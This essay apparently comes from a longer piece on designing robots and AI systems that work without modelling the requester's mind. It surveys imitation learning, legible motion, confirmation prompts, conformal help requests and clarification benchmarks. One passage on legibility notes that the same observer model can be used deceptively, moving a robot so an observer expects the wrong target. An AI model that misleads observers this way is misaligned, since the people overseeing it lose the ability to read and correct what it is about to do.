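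A robot learning from demonstrations sees everything the demonstrator reacted to, along with much that the demonstrator ignored, and can't tell which is which. Researchers call this problem causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes it as naturally occurring and fundamental. In driving, a policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a related case, in which a policy that receives its own recent history learns to repeat its last action. If a demonstrator waits for the first 100 frames of a recording and moves for the next 100, repeating the previous action is correct at 198 of the 199 transitions, or 99.5%, but a robot that follows this rule will wait forever.

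The problem persists in recent systems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), objects that happen to be in view during demonstrations can mislead robots that learn from camera images. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers have also found that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are largely insensitive to changes in the instruction's wording. If a policy mostly ignores the instruction, ambiguity in the requester's words has little effect on what the robot does.

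More data of the same kind does not necessarily help, since a thousand demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup are no more informative about the bowl than ten. The robot needs demonstrations in which the bowl is not beside the cup, or some other way to learn which of the two matters. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that each used a different set of inputs, then tried them out to find the right set. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets. The method's first tests also used fairly simple artificial settings. Engineers can instead let the robot act and ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reaches. This works more generally but takes a lot of the expert's time. According to the 2026 paper, nobody has shown that a fix designed for one form of causal confusion also works for another.

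*GABRIL* (2025) records where people look during a demonstration and trains the network to concentrate on the same parts of the image. If the person looks at the cup and hardly glances at the bowl, the gaze data favour the rule about the cup. The training uses information about a human mind, but the resulting robot can still be mind-blind, because it doesn't need to estimate anyone's attention while it runs.

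Inferring a reward does not prevent causal confusion either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which robots learned rewards from people's comparisons and rankings. Causal confusion appeared in all three tasks, even with many comparisons. When people gave input intended to teach, the robots learned from fewer examples, but the confusion remained.

### Which parts should the learner copy?

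Even a learner that ignores the bowl has to decide whether the demonstrator's method matters or only the result. In the best-known experiment on this question, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds a woman who switched on a lamp by bending forward and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her clutching a blanket around herself as if she were cold. Later, 69% of the infants in the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013, *Beyond rational imitation*). Infants in both groups also switched on the lamp by hand.

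The original explanation was that infants understood why the woman used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had some reason to do so, but if she was holding a blanket, she had no choice. A robot that only copied would use its head after either demonstration, while a robot that inferred only that the lamp should be on would use its hand after either. The infants seemed to be doing something more sophisticated than either robot.

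Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they repeated the experiment, they got a similar result: 71.4% of infants used their heads when the woman's hands had been free, and 28.6% when her hands had been occupied. For another group, she wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied when she touched the lamp, but 73.3% of these infants used their heads. If the infants had been reasoning about why she used her head, this figure should have stayed low.

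Markus Paulus and colleagues instead proposed that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies can do. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, as the woman did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that Paulus's results had other explanations. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in imitation between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children in total. But their groups were small, and the experimenter did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think the blanket was necessary.

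Two members of the original team have also revised their account. Király and colleagues point out that the old explanation was hard to refute, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rationality. In a new experiment with 69 infants, whether the woman's hands were free or occupied affected copying only if she first made eye contact and called the infant by name. The effect disappeared when she switched on the lamp without engaging with the infant, although the infants watched her for about as long. The team concluded that infants copy an odd method when they think somebody is teaching it to them.

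That doesn't explain why the infants who had got used to the blanket also copied the woman, since she addressed them and her hands were occupied. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that infants infer the reasons behind a demonstration. If distraction explains the results, a machine with limited attention and no model of other minds might produce the same pattern.

### Showing a task instead of doing it

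Adults act differently when they want to teach. A cook who is showing a beginner how to prepare chicken might wash their hands where the beginner can see. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which gives this example, models a teacher as someone who considers what an observer will conclude. A literal observer assumes that the person giving a demonstration j was simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to give each reward R a probability, P(R | j). A teacher who wants to convey R chooses demonstrations in proportion to P(R | j)^α, so they favour demonstrations that would lead the observer to R, and a larger α makes this preference stronger. By the same principle, {2, 18, 202} teaches the concept of even numbers better than {2, 2, 2}, although both sets fit it.

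In the first experiment, people moved across a grid towards one of three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner where the goal was chose a revealing route in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who just had to get there.

The second experiment used coloured tiles. Reaching a yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them only collected points, while the other half, the teachers, also earned a bonus based on how well a partner would do on a different grid after watching them. The teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and often walked in loops, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. An ordinary inverse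 reinforcement learning program, which assumed that people were just doing the task, learned the rewards better from the teachers than from the others.

A robot that learned by behavioural cloning would probably do worse with these teachers, because it would copy the loops. In a later paper, *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) note that if the learner only has to repeat the same activity, the best way to teach it is to do it and let the learner copy the exact actions. Richer teaching is for lessons that the learner will apply elsewhere. Someone teaching a copying robot should therefore do the task normally, without exaggerating.

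The later paper also tested human observers, who learned more from a good demonstration than from being told how to interpret it. Watching a teacher's demonstration instead of an ordinary one multiplied the odds of a correct judgement about a tile by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. In another experiment, about how special tiles worked, telling them this made no detectable difference.

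### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

If a person is teaching, a robot might learn more from their demonstration by taking this into account. But it may not be able to tell whether the person is teaching or just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which assumption is safer. They illustrate the problem with a robot that is allowed to walk on pavement but has to learn from a demonstration whether it is also allowed to walk on grass.

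If grass is allowed, a literal human, who is only trying to get somewhere, takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time. A pedagogic human always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. Both stay on the pavement if grass is forbidden. Suppose a robot starts out thinking grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the human is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If it assumes the human is pedagogic, the probability is 1, because a pedagogic human would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

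Milli and Dragan define four types of player. Here d is a demonstration, r is a reward, and r(d) is the demonstration's score under that reward. The formulas assume all rewards are equally likely at first.

| Type | What it does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human, H₀ | Pursues the reward, with some random error | P(d given r) ∝ exp(r(d)) |
| Literal robot, R₀ | Infers the reward, assuming a literal human | P(r given d) ∝ P(d given r) for H₀ |
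| Pedagogic human, H₁ | Chooses demonstrations that teach the literal robot | P(d given r) ∝ P(r given d) for R₀ |
| Pedagogic robot, R₁ | Infers the reward, assuming a pedagogic human | P(r given d) ∝ P(d given r) for H₁ |

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human and a robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

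The proof has three steps:

1. R₁ is the best possible response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, because teaching is meant to improve on the literal human's behaviour.
3. R₀ is the best possible response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀.

In any game where the human and the robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human, provided that robots respond perfectly and that human teaching does no harm.

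An invented scoring rule for the grass example shows how this works. The robot scores 1 minus the square of the error in its probability, so certainty in the truth earns 1 and certainty in the opposite earns 0. The average scores are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The literal robot's worst average is 0.83 and the pedagogic robot's is 0.75. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good in every such game, but which robot is the better choice overall depends on how many people are pedagogic. With these scores, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than 60% are.

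Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight rewards was correct. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot should have done better there, as it did when simulated humans followed the teaching model exactly.

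Part of the explanation is that many would-be teachers didn't behave as the model expected. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% of the would-be teachers taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. A drop of that size would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

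A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help a robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan tested a model in which people mix teaching and doing from step to step. It predicted the actions of people who were trying to teach far better than either simple model, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot's guesses more accurate. They also proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can be a worse guide to goals.

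The proof uses nine observations, which could be the first steps of nine people walking to a left or a right door. Of the three who want the left door, two step left and one steps straight ahead. Of the six who want the right door, two step straight ahead and four step right. Model A has all these proportions correct. Model B is the same except that it swaps the two proportions for the right door, so it predicts that two thirds of those people will step straight ahead. The recorded steps are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

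Now a robot uses each model to work out which door people want, assuming at first that both are equally popular. Steps to the left or right reveal the door under either model, so only the three steps straight ahead are ambiguous. For these, model A gives each door a probability of 1/2. Model B gives the right door 2/3, which happens to be the share of those three people who wanted it. The probability of identifying all nine people's doors correctly is 1/8, or 0.125, with model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, with model B. Model B does better because its mistake about people's steps cancels out the robot's mistake about how popular the doors are. If the robot had known that the right door was twice as popular, model A would have done as well. But a designer who improves only the model of behaviour can make the robot worse at inferring goals.

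These findings suggest that less recursion can be safer, at least when a robot doesn't know whether people are teaching. They do not show that a robot can do without modelling the person's mind, because the literal robot still infers the person's goal by keeping a probability for each of the eight possible rewards and updating it at every step. Milli and Dragan did not test a robot that only copied the demonstrations.

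The literal robot also did well partly because some of the people were modelling it. Milli and Dragan suggest that researchers could help people become better teachers instead of making robots more pedagogic, and that simpler robots might be easier to teach. But people can teach a robot well only if they can predict how it will interpret their demonstrations.

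## Legible interfaces: letting the person do the modelling

People don't need to predict how a robot will interpret them if the robot shows them in time. Suppose someone asks a mind-blind robot for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The robot picks one by a fixed rule and makes its choice obvious before handing the key over. The requester knows which key they want, so they can accept the choice or correct it. The requester works out what the robot is about to do, so the robot never has to estimate what the requester wants.

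Letting the person do the modelling depends on legibility, which is how early and how correctly an observer can tell what a system is about to do. The system also needs a fixed way of responding when the person objects.

### Four ways to settle on a key

A menu of allowed tasks works before the robot has chosen anything. *Co-speech gestures for human-robot collaboration* (2023) describes an assembly robot with more than 20 spoken commands and seven combinations of speech and gesture. If someone asks for a part and points, the robot picks the part of that type closest to their wrist. They can also stop, pause or restart the robot at any time. With this robot, the requester could say "give me the red key" while holding a hand over the middle one. To follow the wrist convention, the robot would need only a lookup table and a way to measure distance.

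A preview shows what the robot has chosen before it moves. It might shine a light on the left-hand key and wait for a yes or a no. If the three keys are equally likely and the robot offers them one at a time, the requester answers once if the first key is right and twice otherwise, because rejecting two keys leaves only the third. The average is 1.67 answers, close to the 1.58 bits of missing information. With 200 household objects, the same procedure would take about 100 answers on average, so previews work best when something else has already narrowed the choice.

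Spoken confirmation puts the robot's choice into words, such as "Do you want the red key on the left-hand hook?" If the robot asked only "Do you want the red key?", the requester would say yes and might still get the wrong one. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work by Tellex and colleagues on robots that ask people for help. One of their methods always uses the same request, while another models the surroundings and the listener's understanding of language, so it can choose a more specific phrase when a short one would be ambiguous. A mind-blind robot could do part of this by checking how many objects its own phrase fits. If "the red key" fits three, it should also mention the hook.

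Legible motion shows the robot's choice while the robot is still acting on it. The arm swings wide to the right, and the requester sees that it is heading for the right-hand key and has time to say "stop".

### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legible motion can differ from the motion people expect. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In the paper's example, a robot reaches for the right-hand of two objects. The straight path is predictable, but at first it looks much like the path to the left-hand object. A path that bulges to the right is more legible, although someone who knew the goal would not expect the detour.

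To measure legibility, Dragan and her colleagues needed a model of how an observer infers the robot's goal. They assumed that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the robot's hand started at S and has now reached Q, the observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G)) ÷ Z

Here C is the cost of the movement so far, V(Q, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is inverse planning with the roles reversed, because the person now infers the robot's goal. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving how much closer the hand has come to each goal.

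The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal, R, while the robot moves:

Legibility = ∫ P(R | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, when the observer most needs the information. A predictable planner minimises the cost of the path, while a legible planner maximises this average.

In an invented example, two red keys lie 60 centimetres apart, each 50 centimetres from the robot's hand, and the robot's target is the one on the right. Cost is distance in units of ten centimetres, and the observer initially considers both keys equally likely to be the target. The table gives the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand key at three moments, and the last row gives the average of the three, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

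| | Straight path (50 cm) | Wide path (57 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Halfway | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Legibility | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The wide path is 14% longer, but it gives the requester better evidence early on. A planner that cared only about legibility might exaggerate much more. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how surprising a path can be. Novices found the more legible paths easier to read up to that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the robot's goal.

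### Does seeing the goal help?

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues later had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2015). The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last of which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The researchers deliberately chose functional paths that were hard to read, so comparing legible with predictable motion is more informative.

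When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time they took to finish the order did not fall significantly. Some people who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure, which slowed them down. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference, because the straight path was already clear enough. One participant noticed that the robot always took the cups in the same order and could therefore identify the next one almost at once, even with functional motion.

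But these people only had to follow the robot's choice, whereas the requester with the red keys also has to notice when that choice is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have failed 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the others. They could push it by hand towards the right hole. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgement of when to step in, but with only ten people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

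The robot's competence made a clearer difference. People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the good robot's. That is about five uncorrected mistakes per person with the poor robot and fewer than one with the good robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. A robot that picks among three red keys at random would depend heavily on people catching its mistakes, so this result is discouraging.

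The experiment also illustrates how a robot can accept a correction without modelling the person's mind. When the person let go, the arm headed for the nearest hole. A key-fetching robot could follow the same rule, so that a push towards the middle key meant "take that one". Many learning systems instead treat a push as evidence about what the person wants from the task in general, which is goal inference.

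### Whose mind is in the formula?

Legible motion seems to reintroduce the kind of model that the ban excludes, because P(G | path so far) is a forecast of what an observer will believe about the robot's goal. A mind-blind system is not allowed to keep any estimate of its requester's beliefs, even beliefs about the robot's goal rather than the requester's own.

If the keys always hang in the same places, designers can avoid this problem by calculating the paths in advance. A robot that stores and replays those paths models the person's mind no more than one that replays any other recorded movement.

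A robot that runs the formula on new arrangements of keys is harder to classify, because it calculates a number that stands for somebody's belief. But the formula is the same for everyone and uses only the positions of the hand and the keys, so the robot learns nothing about the particular person making the request. The formula is a design-time model, and a robot that uses it this way can reasonably count as mind-blind.

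A robot may have to model its requester's mind if it adapts its movements to that particular person. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a version of legibility that accounts for the observer's viewpoint by projecting the path and the possible goals onto a plane facing them. If the requester always sits in the same chair, designers can build the viewpoint in. But a robot that tracks where the requester is standing, works out how its arm looks from there and predicts what they will conclude is estimating their beliefs as it runs. *SLOT-V* also presents a way to learn models of observers from data. A robot that doesn't model its requester's mind could use this method only if the learning ended before it met them.

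Fixing the model in advance can therefore satisfy the definition of a mind-blind system, but it doesn't address all the reasons for the ban. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot reaching for the right-hand key can use the same model of the observer with the opposite aim, choosing a path that makes the observer expect it to take the left-hand one. The observer is protected because designers fix the aim as well as the model, and because the model covers only reaching movements, so it would be of little use for persuading an operator to do anything.

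Designers can also avoid modelling the observer's inferences by using an agreed signal, such as a lamp beside the chosen key. But people have to learn what the signal means. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot with status lights that showed whether it was moving or standing still. Users at first thought the lights showed whether it had detected their gestures.

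### Saying it aloud before acting

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment on spoken confirmation. The 32 participants each worked with a robot on two simulated tasks, stocking a shop and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient. For half of them, the robot said what it had understood and asked for confirmation before acting, while for the rest it acted without asking. Within each half, the robot interpreted requests correctly for some people and was made to misread them for the others, for example by treating "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities. A second robot made scripted indirect requests so that every participant saw how the first one handled them.

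Only correct interpretation was significantly associated with people's sense that they and the robot understood each other. With eight people in each combination, however, the experiment could not rule out an effect of confirmation.

People reported putting more effort into communicating when the robot misread them and when it asked for confirmation. The size of these effects is doubtful because four of the seven standard errors in the main results for people's own effort are printed as 0.002, while the others range from about 0.8 to 1.9. Standard errors that small are implausible with 32 people and a five-point scale, and probably indicate a problem in fitting the statistical model. The direction of the effects is more believable because it agrees with the interviews.

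In those interviews, people found that a robot took the least effort to work with when it silently did the right thing, but they had to notice and fix the mistake when it silently did the wrong thing. Being asked to confirm could also be tiresome when the robot had already understood. One participant wanted a "skip button", and another gave very precise instructions to try to avoid being asked.

The injection task changed people's attitudes. Participants appreciated a robot that checked with them, even when it had understood correctly. Some said hearing a vague request repeated in precise terms helped them clarify what they wanted. A few said the higher stakes had not affected their feelings because they knew the task was a simulation, so real danger might have made confirmation more welcome.

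Whether the robot should confirm a request depends on the stakes. Suppose that confirming takes 5 seconds and that the robot misunderstands one request in ten. If replacing a wrong key takes 30 seconds, skipping confirmation wastes 3 seconds on average, less than confirming would take. If a mistake ruins an injection that took ten minutes to prepare, skipping confirmation wastes 60 seconds on average, even before counting any harm to the patient. A mind-blind robot could allow for this with a fixed list of tasks that always require confirmation.

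The experiment did not directly test a robot that takes requests literally, without modelling the person's mind. To interpret indirect requests correctly, the robot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model instructed to work out what the participant intended. The closest match to a literal robot was the one that misread requests but confirmed them before acting. People had a chance to catch its mistakes, but they still reported little shared understanding. A real literal robot might do somewhat better, because this one also misread descriptions that were imperfect but clear enough to follow.

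### The work that moves to the user

Participants said that when the robot, Tiago, misread them, they switched to direct wording, planned their sentences and searched for the right keyword. One said they had to "think the way Tiago thinks". Another first asked whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder were, and gave the real instruction only after it had identified the correct box, which added a confirmation step the robot didn't have. These workarounds left the robot with less to infer about participants, but they had to think harder about how to address it.

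Users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have made similar adjustments. According to research reviewed in *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), they use direct commands, simplified sentences and keywords to reduce the risk of being misunderstood.

Some people adapt only partly to a robot that takes them literally. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues with 49 people, the median share of indirect requests was 40% with a robot that took them literally and 100% with one that understood them. If someone told the literal robot "I need a salad", it thanked them for the interesting fact and asked for their order. Indirect requests made up 75% of what the average person said when ordering in a simulated restaurant, but 16% when telling the robot to knock down towers of cans. A literal interface may therefore suit a workshop better than a café, where people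 have to give up a habit of politeness to use it.

People may also differ in how well they can model a machine. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Other language models scored each user's messages for signs that the user was considering what the AI knew and could do. Users with higher scores did better with the AI, but the scores did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The AI also tended to give better answers when users considered its perspective more than they usually did.

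This suggests that successful users supply some of the theory of mind. The study was observational, and the scores came from the users' own messages, so a clear, detailed message might receive a high score and produce a good answer even if its writer hadn't thought about the AI at all. Riedl and Weidmann reduced this problem by controlling for the length and readability of the messages, and by calculating each user's general score from their messages about other questions. In the main analysis, the difference between working alone and working with the AI was only just distinguishable from zero, though a narrower measure of perspective-taking gave a clearer result. Both language models date from 2024, and users may need to do less with newer ones. Neither model was mind-blind, so the study doesn't show how much perspective-taking users of a mind-blind system would need to do.

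### People who cannot supervise, and effects that nobody can see

An interface that relies on the user's judgement will work badly for some of the people who most need help. A blind person cannot watch a robot's arm, someone with dementia may be unable to choose among three previews, and young children may struggle to work out why a machine misunderstood them. Speech can help a person who cannot see a screen, and a menu with a few large buttons can help someone who finds speech difficult. But if a person cannot reliably recognise the right option, showing them the options more clearly won't be enough. A carer could make the choice, or the robot could infer what the person wants, which a mind-blind robot is not allowed to do.

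The experiments provide little evidence about such users. Wang and colleagues required participants to be able to stand for an hour and have normal colour vision. Zhang and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 38, mostly from universities. These are sensible choices for a laboratory study, but they leave out many people who might want a household robot.

Other users could supervise the system but won't. Someone who has approved 50 harmless previews may approve the next one without looking, especially if the system interrupts them for every small choice. A person may also use a robot because they are busy with something else, as when a mechanic under a car asks it for a spanner.

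Legibility also covers only what an observer can perceive in time to intervene. A robot that reaches slowly for the right-hand key shows which key it has chosen, but not whether that key still fits the door. A software agent can send an email instantly, with no movement to watch. It can display the message first, but the requester may not realise how the recipient will take it. A preview that names the branch of code the agent is about to delete will not show that a colleague still needs it.

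A city's transit plan is harder still. A map can show where the lines will run, but some of the most important effects will appear only years later, when people have moved house or changed jobs because of the lines. The system could simulate those effects, but it would have to predict how residents would behave, which takes the kind of knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep out of such an AI. If the plan contained a thousand separate decisions, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours, not counting the time to consider how the decisions affect one another.

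## Acting when the task is still ambiguous: asking, or helping without a goal

Even with conventions, demonstrations or legible motion, several red keys may still fit the request. The robot can then ask which key the requester wants, or do something that helps whichever one they want, such as bringing them all.

### When to ask

A robot that asked about every conceivable alternative would never get anything done, so it needs a rule for deciding which alternatives are serious. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) bases this rule on conformal prediction, the statistical method that the temporal-logic translator also uses to decide when to request help. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick the correct letter, and the probability it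 gives each letter is that option's score.

Language models can be confidently wrong, so nobody knows in advance how reliable a score of 0.4 is. Engineers therefore use N example requests to set a threshold. For each request, they record the score the model gave the right option, then rank these scores from highest to lowest. To allow an error rate of ε, they use the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. The robot then keeps every option that scores at least that much. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

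Suppose that in nine past requests the right options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and that the engineers accept a 20% error rate. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.30.

| New request | Left key | Middle key | Right key | Not listed | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The red key" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Asks "left or middle?" |
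| "The red key by the window" | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Hands over the left key |
| "The good key" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 | Keeps no option and asks for help |

The method guarantees that the robot will keep the right option at least 80% of the time. If a new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to land in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The robot discards that option only if its score lands in one of the bottom two places.

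That 80% is an average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score a correct option received at any step.

As with the translator, the guarantee covers only requests like those in the examples. It also holds only if the person answers correctly, the model's input text mentions every relevant object, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. But the scores don't have to be accurate, because poor scores only make the robot ask more questions. When the team replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot's plans were still right 87% of the time, but its question rate rose from 67% to 86%.

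In a food-sorting test with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A second robot, in an office kitchen, had a target of 85%. It chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked in 67% of the tasks. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their scores sum to a chosen total, it had to ask in 81% of the tasks to choose a correct plan equally often.

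Many of these requests were ambiguous by design, so a robot in ordinary use might ask less often. But the robot interrupted 92% of food-sorting jobs to ask, which lends some support to Christiano's worry that constantly consulting the user would soon become impractical.

### Does asking take a model of the requester?

A robot can decide when to ask a question without modelling the person's mind, by counting the options above a threshold. If a lookup returns every red key in reach, the robot can ask which one to use whenever there is more than one, and it can look up the answer ("the middle one") in the same way.

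KnowNo's options and scores are harder to classify, because they come from a language model trained on human writing. Some of what the model contributes is design-time knowledge, as when it scores a plastic bowl higher than a metal one for the microwave, whoever is asking. But in the food-sorting test, the model was given some of a simulated person's likes and dislikes and had to score the next step accordingly. Those scores work as an estimate of what the requester wants, so that version of KnowNo is not mind-blind.

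Because the guarantee holds for any scores, designers could use scores that contain no information about the requester. Suppose a robot always gives three matching keys a score of 1/3 each. After calibration on similar requests, the threshold is also 1/3, so all three keys remain as candidates and the robot asks every time. A robot that has seen the requester heading for the left door might score the keys at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and act at once. If the requester answers correctly, the robot that always asks will be right at least as often, so the main benefit of inferring intent in this setting is fewer questions.

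Choosing a good question can involve intent inference too. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats clarification as a Bayesian update about the user's true goal, and scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability of that goal. A mind-blind system could instead pick the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. With 200 household objects, "Is it in the kitchen?" might rule out half. Eight such questions are enough to find one object, far fewer than it would take to offer the objects one at a time.

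A question that splits the possibilities evenly is no use if the requester doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, therefore examines both which missing information affects success and whether users can supply it. Designers can build in general knowledge about what users can answer, such as that they usually know what a program should do but not which file needs changing. But an agent that worked out what its current user knows would be inferring that user's beliefs.

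### Noticing that something is missing

A software agent may have to discover that its instructions are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened the reports, leaving out important details, and then played a user who knew the full version.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete reports when it was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. When it was told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about 3% of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged just as strongly, asked about 93% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found prompting insufficient, because models either asked about every query or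 asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

When agents did ask questions, the answers helped. Claude Sonnet 4, when required to ask, achieved 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. It explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per task, compared with Qwen's six. Vijayvargiya and colleagues caution that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

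*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the problem harder by withholding three to five pieces of information from each of 300 tasks. An agent had to ask about all of them to succeed. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of the missing pieces it asked about.

| | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps found | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask | Gaps found |
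|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

This scoring is harsh, because an agent that has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. All four models are also several months old, and newer ones may do better. But the test shows why asking everything at the start doesn't work. Without access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%, because many became apparent only once it had started the task.

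Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a hidden gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming. The reward doesn't refer to the user's goals or beliefs, which is encouraging for building a mind-blind system that asks questions, but the training might still have produced a model of the user inside the network.

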